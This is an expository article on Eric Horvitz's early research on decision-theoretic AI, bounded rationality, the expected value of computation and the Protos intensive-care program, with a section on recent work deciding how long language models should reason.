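# Eric Horvitz's early research on decision-theoretic AI and bounded rationality

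## Why decision theory seemed too costly for AI

Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist and physician, now Chief Scientific Officer at Microsoft. As a student at Stanford University in the 1980s, he studied how an AI system should act when it is uncertain and has no time to finish its calculations. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, defines the rational action as the one with the best average result, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The theory of bounded rationality concerns agents with limited time, memory or knowledge. Many AI researchers of the period thought that such agents lacked the resources to use decision theory and needed rules of thumb. Horvitz wanted to extend decision theory so that a system would also take into account what it loses by spending time on reasoning.

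Horvitz came to Stanford interested in neuroscience, and graduate classes there turned him towards AI, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). He worked in the Medical Computer Science Group, which the physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe had created within Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory. Ronald Howard, a leading figure in decision analysis (applying decision theory to real choices), was the principal adviser for Horvitz's dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, which Shortliffe and George Dantzig of the operations research department also approved. The dissertation is dated December 1990, but The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) gives 1991 for the PhD and 1994 for the MD. Horvitz therefore finished the MD after joining Microsoft, which hired him in 1993 along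 with David Heckerman and Jack Breese, fellow specialists in probabilistic AI (Helm, *Improbable Inspiration*, 1996).

### Probability, utility and belief networks

A treatment choice from Horvitz's dissertation shows how decision theory works. A patient in intensive care may have hypovolemia (too little fluid in the blood vessels) or left-ventricular failure (the heart pumps too weakly). Extra fluid helps with hypovolemia but can harm a patient with heart failure. Suppose the doctor puts the probability of hypovolemia at 70% and that of heart failure at 30%, and rates each outcome for the patient from 0 to 100. Each rating is a utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is for the decision maker.

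| Action | Utility if hypovolemia (70%) | Utility if heart failure (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give fluid | 90 | 20 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 |
| Give a heart drug | 30 | 80 | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45 |

Fluid is the better choice. Then the doctor notices swollen neck veins. If 80% of heart-failure patients have them and only 10% of hypovolemia patients do, then among 100 patients like this one, 24 have swollen veins and heart failure, and 7 have swollen veins and hypovolemia. The probability of hypovolemia drops to 7 in 31, or about 23%. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The expected utility of fluid falls to 36 and that of the drug rises to 69, so the doctor should switch to the drug.

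John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had given this procedure its foundation in the 1940s by proving that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Horvitz called reasoning "normative" if it follows the axioms of probability and utility.

The arithmetic is easy with one finding but becomes unmanageable with many. Twenty yes-or-no findings can occur in more than a million combinations, and in principle a doctor needs a probability for each combination under each disease. A belief network reduces the number of probabilities needed. It is a graph of uncertain variables whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. In the example, one arrow would run from the diagnosis to the neck veins and another from the diagnosis to, say, the patient's urine output. The absence of an arrow between veins and urine means that once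 the doctor knows the diagnosis, the state of the veins gives no further information about the urine. Each variable then needs probabilities only for the combinations of its direct causes.

### The case for rules of thumb

Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of organisations, framed the dispute in 1955. He observed that decision theory defines rational action for an agent with unlimited powers of calculation. Real agents have limits, so they satisfice, which means they accept a solution that is good enough instead of seeking the best. A house seller who satisfices sets a price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without estimating the chance of a better one next month. For AI researchers, this justified looking for procedures that worked tolerably well, whether or not those procedures agreed with decision theory.

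Medicine was the field where people had tried probabilistic methods. From the early 1960s, several teams of doctors and computer scientists wrote probabilistic programs to diagnose heart disease, acute abdominal pain and kidney failure. Horvitz records that these programs performed about as well as experts within very narrow areas. To keep the calculations manageable, their designers assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that all symptoms were independent once the disease was known. Both assumptions are often false, and they become harder to defend as a program covers more of medicine.

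G. Anthony Gorry, who had built two of the programs, lost confidence in the approach. By 1973 he was writing that the informal methods of expert doctors "can accommodate the greater complexity of real clinical situations". The complaint was that a broad probabilistic program would need more numbers than anyone could collect or process, and that doctors would find its reasoning alien, since they do not explain a diagnosis to each other by multiplying probabilities.

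Shortliffe shared these worries. In the mid-1970s he and Bruce Buchanan devised certainty factors for MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". Each rule carried a certainty factor between −1 and 1, an expert's estimate of how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the hypothesis. Simple formulas combined the factors. If two rules with positive factors *x* and *y* supported the same hypothesis, their combined factor was *x* + *y* − *xy*. For two rules in a chain, the factors were multiplied. An expert could add a rule without changing the others. According to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, the scheme became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

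### The reply from Shortliffe's own group

The sharpest criticism of certainty factors came from students in the group that Shortliffe had created. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, revived a forty-year-old proof by the physicist R. T. Cox. The proof starts from what people would want of any measure of belief, which the three set out as seven properties:

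- A proposition must be precise enough to be definitely true or false.
- A single real number can express a degree of belief.
- A person can assign such a number to any precise proposition.
- Belief in one proposition may depend on what else the person knows.
- Belief in "Q and R" follows from belief in Q together with belief in R on the supposition that Q is true.
- Belief in "not Q" falls as belief in Q rises.
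- Propositions that are logically equivalent deserve equal belief.

Any measure with all seven properties obeys the axioms of probability, perhaps after a change of scale. A researcher who prefers another scheme must therefore give up or alter at least one of the properties.

Some researchers could answer Cox's proof with Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival account of evidence that drops the third property. Its co-inventor Glenn Shafer imagined hearing that the streets are slippery from Fred, who speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly the other 20%. Turning this into a degree of belief with probability theory requires two more numbers: how likely slippery streets were beforehand, and how often Fred happens to be right when careless. Shafer's theory lets a person leave them out and report a range from 0.8 to 1. Horvitz and colleagues replied that most decision analysts would insist on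 the missing numbers, because a decision has to be based on something. That position is reasonable for a doctor who must act, but less compelling for someone who only wants to report what the evidence supports, so Cox's proof clarifies the disagreement without ending it.

Certainty factors fared worse, because the original scheme contradicted itself. Its definition of a certainty factor implied that the order in which evidence arrives affects the result, while its formula for combining factors gave the same result in any order. Heckerman had repaired the contradiction, but the repaired formula agrees with Bayes' theorem only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. MYCIN's designers had wanted to avoid the independence assumptions of the early probabilistic programs, but they had adopted a stricter and less obvious one. This assumption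 is almost impossible to satisfy with three or more competing diseases, even when the older ones hold.

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), attributed the problem to the rules themselves. Logical rules are modular. Someone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they never meet, regardless of how they learned the lines are parallel or what else they know. Uncertain rules lack this property, most clearly when two causes compete to explain one symptom. Their example of a symptom was a burglar alarm going off, which either a burglary or an earthquake could cause.

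Heckerman later gave a version with numbers. Mr. Holmes gets calls from two neighbours, one a practical joker and the other more reliable, about an alarm at his house. The rules from the calls to "alarm" have factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95. The rule from "alarm" to "burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the support for burglary is 0.94. Then Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. A rule system treats the news as further evidence that the alarm sounded, so it also raises the support for burglary, to 0.99. By common sense, the news should make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm.

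A belief network gets this right. Arrows run from burglary and from earthquake to alarm, from alarm to each neighbour's call, and from earthquake to the newscast. With the probabilities that Heckerman attached to the arrows, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.16%. The newscast then raises the probability that the alarm really sounded from 17% to 73%, but lowers that of a burglary to 0.06%. No fixed factor on the rule "if alarm, then burglary" can produce both changes.

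Adding a rule doesn't solve the problem either. A rule that lowers belief in burglary after an earthquake would also apply when Holmes has heard nothing about an alarm, and then the earthquake has no bearing on burglars. Writing a separate rule for nearly every combination of observations can give the right answers, but the number of rules then grows exponentially. When Heckerman and Horvitz added the possibility that the phone call was an April Fools' prank, the rule set doubled, whereas the network needed new probabilities only for the phone call. Heckerman's six-variable network takes 12 probabilities, while a full table for six yes-or-no variables takes 63.

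This answered much of Gorry's complaint about the quantity of numbers. But the argument concerned what rules can express, and neither the 1986 nor the 1987 paper measured how often a program such as MYCIN gave worse advice because of its hidden assumptions. The 1986 paper also conceded that certainty factors were quick to compute, and suggested that a probabilist might look for a method that let the user control the trade-off between speed and correctness. Horvitz went on to look for such a method.

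### The right answer, too late

The need for such a method became plain in 1987, when Gregory Cooper, who also advised Horvitz on the dissertation, proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. NP is a large class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in that class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Every known exact method for belief networks takes time that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the size of the network. If each added variable doubled the work, a one-second calculation would take about 17 minutes with ten more variables and about 12 days with twenty.

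Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case, and many networks are far easier. The hard ones have more than one path between the same two variables, and Horvitz pointed out in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) that medicine often requires such networks. Approximation does not remove the worst-case difficulty, because Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* discusses both results.

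Slowness matters because the world changes while a program runs. The Tech reports that in a 2025 talk Horvitz asked what a system "huffing and puffing to finish its computation" should do if the patient is gasping for breath. Scott Musman, a consultant who designed a belief network for the US Navy, told Helm that earlier mathematical methods gave the right answer about an incoming threat in two to three minutes, but a missile would strike in thirty seconds.

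Horvitz accepted that, under enough time pressure, a crude rule can have a higher expected value than a complete decision-theoretic analysis, a fact that he wrote can "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". But he did not accept Simon's remedy, because a satisficing program may fall far short of the utility that a better analysis would have reached in the time available. In intensive care, that shortfall can harm the patient. Whether a shortcut is good enough depends on the stakes, the urgency and the quality of the alternatives, all of which decision theory can weigh.

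The British statistician I. J. Good, whom Horvitz thanked in his dissertation, had already distinguished two types of rationality. Type I rationality means maximising expected utility while ignoring any utility lost by reasoning, and type II rationality means maximising what remains after subtracting that loss. Suppose a full analysis would improve the choice of treatment by 5 points of utility, but the patient would lose 8 points waiting for it. A type I reasoner would complete the analysis, while a type II reasoner would treat the patient now. Horvitz adopted the type II standard. Good's definition does not explain how a program can estimate the gain and the loss before doing the analysis, and Horvitz's expected value of computation was an attempt to do that.

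## Calculating whether more thinking is worth the delay

To compare the gain from further reasoning with the loss, Horvitz first split the value of a computed result into two parts. Suppose a program is working out which treatment to recommend. The object-level utility, u_o, is how good the recommendation is for the patient, ignoring how long the program took. The cost of reasoning, u_i, is what the patient loses during the wait. The comprehensive value of the result is the difference:

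u_c = u_o − u_i

Delay is the main drawback of further computation, but Horvitz also counted memory use and the trouble a doctor may have in following the program's reasoning. The simplest method is to subtract these drawbacks from the value of the answer, but this works only when a minute's delay does the same harm whatever the answer turns out to be. In an intensive-care example from 1987, Horvitz instead multiplied the value of the answer by a factor that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as time passes.

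The expected value of computation (EVC) is the expected change in comprehensive value from computing further before acting. A program should keep computing while the EVC is positive and act once it is not. In the earlier example, a full analysis gains 5 points but loses 8 to delay, so its EVC is −3.

The result of a calculation is unknown until it finishes, so the expected value of computation (EVC) weights each possible result by its probability. Suppose another ten seconds of computing has a 30% chance of raising the treatment's value to the patient by 20 points and otherwise changes nothing. The expected gain is 6 points. If the delay lowers that value by 4 points, the EVC is 2 and the program should continue.

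Horvitz could estimate such numbers in advance because it is often easier to predict how fast a method improves its answer than to find the answer. An engineer can run the method on many problems and record its progress, derive the rate mathematically, or make an informed guess. Doctors can estimate how fast a given kind of patient deteriorates. The EVC is only as accurate as these estimates, which someone has to supply for each method and each kind of emergency.

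### The best time to stop

Horvitz worked through a case in which both parts follow simple formulas. The value of the answer rises quickly at first and levels off near 1, while the cost of delay grows steadily with computing time, *r*:

u_o = 1 − *e*^(−*kr*) and u_i = *Cr*

Here *k* sets how fast the answer improves, and *C* is the utility lost per second of delay. Another moment of computing is worthwhile as long as the answer improves faster than the cost grows. The answer improves at the rate *k* × *e*^(−*kr*), which falls over time, and the cost grows at the constant rate *C*. The two rates are equal when *e*^(−*kr*) = *C*/*k*, so the best stopping time is

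*r* = −ln(*C*/*k*) / *k*

This holds when *C* is below *k*. The answer improves fastest at the very start, at the rate *k*. If *C* is at least *k*, even the first moment of reasoning costs as much as it gains or more, and the program should act at once. With *k* = 0.1 per second, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of delay per second (*C*) | Best stopping time | Value of the answer | Cost of the delay | Net value |
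|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 seconds | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 9.2 seconds | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 seconds | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.08 | 2.2 seconds | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 or more | act at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Horvitz and Breese published the figures for *C* = 0.04 and *C* = 0.08 in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990). Doubling *C*, the penalty for delay, from 0.04 to 0.08 cuts the best computing time by three quarters and removes nearly all of the net value. If a program ignored urgency and always computed for 23 seconds, the best time when *C* is 0.01, its net value would be −0.25 when *C* is 0.05, and the patient would have been better off without the calculation.

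Horvitz warned that real problems rarely have such neat curves. A program usually has to keep re-estimating the expected value of computation (EVC) as results come in.

### Deadlines and partial results

The example above is a case of urgency, in which the harm grows with every moment of delay. With a deadline, waiting does no harm until a particular moment, after which the answer is worthless or a fixed penalty applies. If the deadline is known, the program should pick whichever method gives the best answer by then. Often the deadline is uncertain, and the program has to weight each possible moment by its probability. For example, a doctor may expect a patient to stop breathing within a few minutes without knowing when. Horvitz also described combinations of urgency and deadlines, such as when a patient stays stable for a while and then starts to deteriorate.

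Ordinary algorithms work poorly when deadlines are uncertain. Computer scientists mostly judged an algorithm by how long it took to finish, which treats an unfinished run as worthless. Horvitz wanted flexible computation, which would let a program stop early and still have a useful answer. More time should improve the answer, slightly less time should make it only slightly worse, and enough time should make it exact. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy described a similar idea for planning in 1988, which they called "anytime" algorithms.

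Suppose a complete answer is worth 100 points and takes 60 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 100 seconds. A method that gives nothing until it finishes has a 40% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 40 points. If the method can also give a rough answer worth 60 points after 20 seconds, the doctor can use that answer whenever the deadline falls between 20 and 60 seconds, which raises the expected value to 64 points.

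Producing usable partial results takes extra work. If that work delayed the complete answer from 60 to 70 seconds, the flexible method's expected value would be 60, still well above the all-or-nothing method's 40. But if the doctor knew that the deadline was at 65 seconds, the flexible method would yield 60 points and the all-or-nothing method 100. Partial results aren't worth the extra work when the all-or-nothing method is sure to have enough time to finish.

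The best method can also change with the urgency of the case. In 1987 Horvitz imagined an intensive-care program with two ways of estimating the probability of a lung condition. One improved its estimate quickly at first, while the other was slower but eventually more accurate. The program should use the slower method for a moderately urgent patient and switch to the quicker one if the patient's oxygen falls dangerously low. If the patient's blood pressure collapses, neither method is worth the delay, and the program should follow a rule that its designers stored in advance, which gives advice almost at once but doesn't improve it with more time.

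The table above shows how a crude rule can be better than calculating. If a stored rule has a value of 0.4 and involves no delay, calculating is better when *C* is 0.01, with a value of 0.67. When *C* is 0.05, calculating can achieve at most 0.15, so a rational program uses the rule. Horvitz's program would accept the rule only because it was better than the alternatives in the case at hand, whereas a satisficing program would accept it because it met some fixed standard.

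### Who decides how long to think about thinking?

Estimating the EVC also takes time. If a program should calculate whether to keep calculating, it seems it should first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end.

Horvitz replied that deciding how long to reason is often far easier than the reasoning itself, whereas this objection assumes it is just as hard. In the example above, finding the best stopping time requires computing one logarithm, while the medical calculation takes many seconds. Horvitz counted the time spent on metareasoning (reasoning about how, and for how long, to reason) against the time available for the problem. If metareasoning takes little time, and small errors in it rarely change the decision, then another level of analysis would add little. Horvitz found that such errors rarely changed the decision in the models he built.

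Horvitz had two ways to limit the computation spent on deciding whether to keep thinking. A program can estimate the expected value of computation (EVC) for one more short step, take the step if the EVC is positive, and then estimate again. Alternatively, its designers can do the hard analysis in advance and store a policy for each type of problem. A stored policy fits individual cases less well but takes almost no computation to apply.

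A program that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. A calculation helps the patient only if it changes what the doctor does, and one more second may not be enough to change it. Suppose each second of delay loses 1 point, the next second alone cannot alter the treatment, and two seconds together would improve it by an expected 10 points. The one-step EVC is −1, so the program stops and misses a net gain of 8. Horvitz knew about this problem and let his program check several steps ahead before stopping, because in his medical cases the EVC usually stayed at or below zero once it had fallen there, but sometimes recovered. Checking further ahead makes the mistake less common but doesn't rule it out, and each check adds to the time spent deciding whether to continue.

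Spending more time on metareasoning can sometimes be worthwhile. Horvitz and Breese considered programs that can spend time planning how to solve a problem and then solve it faster. If *C* is 0.04 and each second of planning adds 0.1 to *k*, the best policy is to plan for about 4 seconds and compute for about 5. The total is close to the 9 seconds the program would have spent without planning, but the net value rises from 0.23 to 0.56. Finding the right division of time is a further level of reasoning. Horvitz and Breese kept it quick by solving the equations beforehand, so the program only has to fill in the numbers.

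The designer therefore decides where the regress stops. Horvitz acknowledged that a program with one level of metareasoning depends on an unstated judgement that the metareasoning is worth the time it takes. In 1987 he had written that limits on metareasoning would often have to come from experience or rules of thumb. Such limits are good enough if the aim is to do better than a program with no metareasoning, but they do not prove that the program makes the best possible use of its time. A follower of Simon could fairly reply that this is still satisficing, now applied to the metareasoning.

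### From optimal decisions to optimal programs

The 1987 paper also named a broader goal, bounded optimality. Horvitz defined it as "the optimization of computational utility", given assumptions about the problems a system expects and the limits on its reasoning resources. In the narrowest version he described, bounded strategic optimality, the system faces a single problem and picks the available method and running time with the highest comprehensive value.

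A wider version of this calculation compares whole systems over a period of time. It multiplies how often each type of problem occurs by the value the system achieves on it, and adds up the results. Suppose an intensive-care unit sees 90 routine cases and 10 unusual ones a month. A system that averages 0.8 on routine cases and 0.2 on unusual ones scores 74. A system that averages 0.6 and 0.9 scores only 63, even though it is far better on unusual cases.

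Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked on the same question in the late 1980s. Their agent chooses at every moment between deliberating and acting by comparing the expected value of each (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002, *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*). Horvitz mostly asked which method to run and for how long, while Russell and Wefald estimated the value of individual computations, such as exploring one more branch of a search. They worked out part of the metareasoning in advance to keep these estimates fast.

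Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed optimising an agent's program rather than the reasoning behind each decision. They argued that no real program can optimise the reasoning behind each decision, because the metareasoning this requires is often harder than the original problem. Of the programs a given computer can run, the bounded-optimal one performs best in the environment it will face. Any metareasoning is part of the program, and the time it takes already counts against the program's performance, so nobody has to decide separately how many levels of metareasoning to use.

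The designer then faces the difficulty of finding the best program, which requires an accurate description of the environment. Russell and Subramanian found such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrated this with a model of automated mail sorting. They also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a computer faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original computer.

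Russell and Subramanian quote Horvitz's 1987 definition and cite him for flexible algorithms, and they trace the idea of accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes to Good and Simon. But they describe bounded optimality as having become current in AI in the mid-1980s, whereas Horvitz states on his web page *Bounded optimality* that his 1987 paper introduced it. Schut and Wooldridge attribute it to work by Russell and colleagues in 1993. Horvitz's formula for comparing systems over time supports his claim to have introduced the general goal and shows that he was already looking beyond single decisions. Russell and Subramanian added an exact definition of the programs being compared and proofs that particular programs are optimal.

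### Deciding how long a language model should reason

Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) costs money and time. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, built a controller called BELT that decides when to cut the reasoning short. It aims for the highest expected value of

correctness − (price per token × number of tokens)

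where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This has the same form as Horvitz's comprehensive value with a steady cost of delay, except that it counts tokens instead of seconds.

At regular points in the reasoning, a small network reads the language model's internal state and estimates four probabilities: that an answer given now would be right, that the final answer would be right, that a right answer will be available at some later point, and that the present answer matches the final one. A simple rule turns these estimates into a decision to stop or continue. If the price per token changes, only the rule needs adjusting.

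Ni and colleagues trained the network on mathematics questions and tested it on five other sets of mathematics problems. BELT cut token use by 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and by 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think, with no loss of accuracy. Capping the length of Qwen3's reasoning to save 40% lowered its accuracy from 67% to 59%. Ni and colleagues also tried a rule that used only the reasoning's length so far and the chance that the current answer was right. When they allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point, this rule's token savings were 9 to 17 percentage points smaller than those from BELT's features. Forecasting what further reasoning would achieve, as the EVC requires, therefore worked better than just measuring confidence in the present answer.

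In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, either answering directly or thinking first. If an answer missed the deadline, the system rejected the sample automatically. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned roughly 0. They tested 600 decisions at each of five deadlines. With 60 seconds allowed, thinking earned 0.123 points more per decision than answering directly. With 2.1 seconds allowed, the advantage was only 0.005, because just 54.5% of the answers in thinking mode arrived in time.

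The late answers would also have been worth more. In another 1,200 decisions with a 2.1-second limit, late answers in thinking mode would have gained 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.05 for those that arrived in time. Nearly all of the on-time answers had involved no thinking, since the mode lets the model choose how much to think. Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrived in time predicted about twice the benefit that thinking delivered, so an EVC estimate for a deadline has to consider value and arrival time together.

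A model that answers only after it finishes thinking provides nothing if the deadline comes first, but a system can also request a direct answer as a backup. Barazandeh and colleagues found that this beat the better single mode by about 0.008 points per decision, averaged over the five deadlines, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. The best model also changed with the deadline, much as the best method did in Horvitz's intensive-care example. Among six configurations of four models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its fast mode delivered the most value within 2.1 seconds, and an accelerated version of Claude Opus 5.5 did so from 4 seconds on.

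Both papers cite Russell and Wefald's 1991 work, not Horvitz's work from the 1980s, for the idea of calculating whether further thinking is worthwhile. Barazandeh and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper by Lin and colleagues, probably one on planning that Horvitz co-wrote. Some other recent papers credit Horvitz by name. *Where Cognition Lives* (2026) includes his 1987 work in the history of the value of computation. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Poh and Horvitz, and *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites Shahaf and Horvitz's 2009 work on using computing time for both current and possible future problems.

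## Trying the method on medical decisions

Horvitz tried the expected value of computation (EVC) on intensive-care emergencies with Protos, a program he built for his dissertation. In one example, a 79-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in stable distress or going into respiratory failure, which can stop her heart. A mechanical ventilator would help if her breathing is failing. But inserting the tube is risky, and a patient may take a long time to come off the machine and may catch pneumonia in the meantime.

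The decision depends on the probability of respiratory failure. Protos calculates it with ALARM, a belief network of 37 variables that Ingo Beinlich built for intensive care. Exact calculation is slow because some of ALARM's variables are connected by more than one path, and it took about 15 minutes on the computers Horvitz used. Protos therefore works with a range for the probability and repeatedly checks whether narrowing it is worth the delay.

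### Putting bounds on a probability

The range comes from bounded conditioning, a method that Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (2013) describe in *Bounded Conditioning*, a paper from the late 1980s that went online much later. The method builds on an exact one by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of belief networks. Pearl's method assumes values for a few well-chosen variables, which cuts the loops in the network so that a fast algorithm can solve it. Each combination of assumed values is a separate subproblem, and the exact probability is the average of the subproblems' answers, weighted by each combination's probability. In ALARM, assuming values for five variables cuts every loop and produces 108 subproblems.

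Pearl's method has to solve all the subproblems before it gives an answer. Bounded conditioning gives a usable result after each one:

1. It calculates the weight of each subproblem, which is the probability of its assumptions given the evidence about the patient.
2. It sorts the subproblems from heaviest to lightest.
3. It solves them in that order.
4. After each one, it calculates a lower bound by supposing that the probability of respiratory failure is 0 in every unsolved subproblem, and an upper bound by supposing that it is 1.

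The gap between the bounds therefore equals the total weight of the unsolved subproblems. Suppose the heaviest subproblem has a weight of 0.6 and gives a 0.5 probability of respiratory failure. It contributes 0.3 to the final probability. The other subproblems, still unsolved, have a total weight of 0.4 and can add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7.

If the next subproblem has a weight of 0.2, solving it will shrink the gap from 0.4 to 0.2. Protos can calculate the size of the new gap in advance, but not where the new bounds will fall. They will be 0.32 and 0.52 if the probability of failure in that subproblem is 10%, and 0.48 and 0.68 if it is 90%.

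The bounds often narrow quickly at first because some subproblems carry more weight than others. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) reported that the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds in a typical ALARM calculation on a 17 MHz computer. Horvitz also analysed a theoretical network in which 14 yes-or-no variables cut the loops, and each takes its likelier value 80% of the time. An exact answer requires solving all 16,384 subproblems, but fewer than 200 are enough to halve the gap. If all the weights were equal, halving it would take half the subproblems.

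### Treat now or keep computing?

To decide about the ventilator, Protos also needs a utility for each outcome. Horvitz used these:

| Action | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No ventilator | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The utility scale comes from Ronald Howard. A person imagines being in the situation and being offered a cure that works instantly but carries some chance of immediate, painless death. The utility of the situation is 1 minus the highest chance of death the person would accept. A utility of 0.4 means the person would accept a 60% chance of death to escape the situation. In Horvitz's example, an expert clinician sets the utilities on the patient's behalf.

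An unnecessary ventilator costs 0.3 (1.0 − 0.7), while a necessary one gains 0.35 (0.4 − 0.05). The decision threshold, *p\**, is the probability of respiratory failure at which the two actions have equal expected utility:

*p\** = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) ≈ 0.46

Above 0.46 the patient should go on the ventilator, and below it she should not.

With the illustrative bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 from above, Protos treats every value between them as equally likely, so if it has to act at once it uses the midpoint, 0.5. Using the ventilator then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, compared with 0.525 for leaving her off it, so the best immediate action is to use the ventilator.

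Solving the next subproblem would narrow the gap to 0.2, and the new midpoint would lie somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Protos treats every position in that range as equally likely. If the midpoint stays above 0.46, the ventilator is still the better choice, so the extra calculation gains nothing. If it falls below 0.46, which has a 31% chance of happening, leaving her off the ventilator is better by 0.02 on average. The expected gain is 0.31 × 0.02, or about 0.006. If waiting does the patient no harm, Protos should continue.

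Now suppose, again for illustration, that if the patient's breathing is failing, her condition worsens during the calculation and the utility of a necessary ventilator drops from 0.4 to 0.38. The delay lowers the ventilator's expected value by 0.01. The chance to change the decision is now worth about 0.009, slightly more than before because the ventilator's expected value has fallen. The EVC is therefore about −0.001, so the patient should go on the ventilator now.

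Horvitz also calculated the value of getting an exact answer instantly, which is the most that any further computing could be worth. Here that value is only about 0.021, so even a small harm from waiting can outweigh it.

The assumption about where the midpoint will fall is a simplification. If a narrower range is equally likely to fall anywhere within the old one, values near the middle become more likely than values near the ends, which conflicts with the starting assumption that all values were equally likely. Horvitz acknowledged this conflict and accepted it because the simplification gave him a formula that is very quick to compute.

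Protos applies the formula before each subproblem and stops in one of three ways:

- **Proof:** both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, so further computing cannot change the decision.
- **No net value:** the EVC falls to zero or below while the threshold is still between the bounds. Protos then recommends the better action at the midpoint.
- **Reflex:** a quick estimate based on earlier cases indicates that even calculating the weights would take too long, and Protos recommends an action immediately.

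The threshold changes while Protos computes. In the ventilator example it rises from 0.46 to 0.48, because a delayed ventilator does less good, so it takes a higher probability of failure to justify the risk. To describe such changes, Horvitz asked an intensive-care physician how fast the risk of death grows during a delay, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per second.

### Nine test cases

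Horvitz published nine cases, three for each of three belief networks. Each was a choice between treatments for two conditions, either of which could explain the patient's symptoms. He compared Protos with two simpler policies, one that completes the whole calculation before acting and a threshold rule that stops only when both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. To score a decision, he computed the exact probability of each condition from the network and used these probabilities to find the expected utility of the chosen treatment at the time it would begin.

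In the first ALARM case, a patient has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause is either hypovolemia, which requires fluids, or left-ventricular failure, which may require a drug that removes fluid. With the utilities Horvitz chose, the drug was the better choice only if the probability of heart failure exceeded 80%. Protos ruled out a probability that high after one subproblem and recommended fluids after 9 seconds, when the treatment had a value of 0.72. The full calculation would have led to the same treatment after 865 seconds, but the delay would have reduced its value to 0.66.

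In the second case, with different findings, Protos stopped after 89 seconds and 11 subproblems and again recommended fluids. This time an instant exact answer would have favoured the heart-failure drug, with a value of 0.23. Protos's choice had a value of 0.21, still better than the 0.18 for the full calculation. Horvitz's numbers imply that the full calculation would also have ended in fluids, because by then the drug would have lost more than half its benefit for a patient with heart failure. Protos also missed a chance to do better, because the EVC became positive again at about 120 seconds, further ahead than the program checked.

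The other two networks were VentPlan, with 31 variables, and DxNet, with 81. The VentPlan cases were choices between pneumonia and congestive heart failure, and the DxNet cases between pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

| Network and case | Why Protos stopped | Gain over full calculation | Gain over threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM 1 | Proof | 0.06 | 0 |
| ALARM 2 | No net value | 0.03 | 0.01 |
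| ALARM 3 | Proof | 0.02 | 0 |
| VentPlan 1 | No net value | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| VentPlan 2 | Proof | 0.05 | 0 |
| VentPlan 3 | Proof | 0 | 0 |
| DxNet 1 | Proof | 0.51 | 0 |
| DxNet 2 | No net value | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DxNet 3 | Proof | 0.16 | 0 |

Protos beat the full calculation in eight of the nine cases. The exception was VentPlan 3, where the threshold stayed between the bounds until Protos had solved nearly every subproblem, and all the policies scored 0.25. But in six cases Protos stopped exactly when the threshold rule would have, and in the other three, calculating the EVC added between 0.01 and 0.04. Most of the benefit therefore came from using bounds and watching a moving threshold.

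DxNet 2 shows how the EVC can help. Protos stopped early and recommended treating pneumonia, which would also have been the best choice if an exact answer had been available instantly. Following the threshold rule would have meant waiting longer and treating an embolism instead, because the best treatment would have changed during the delay.

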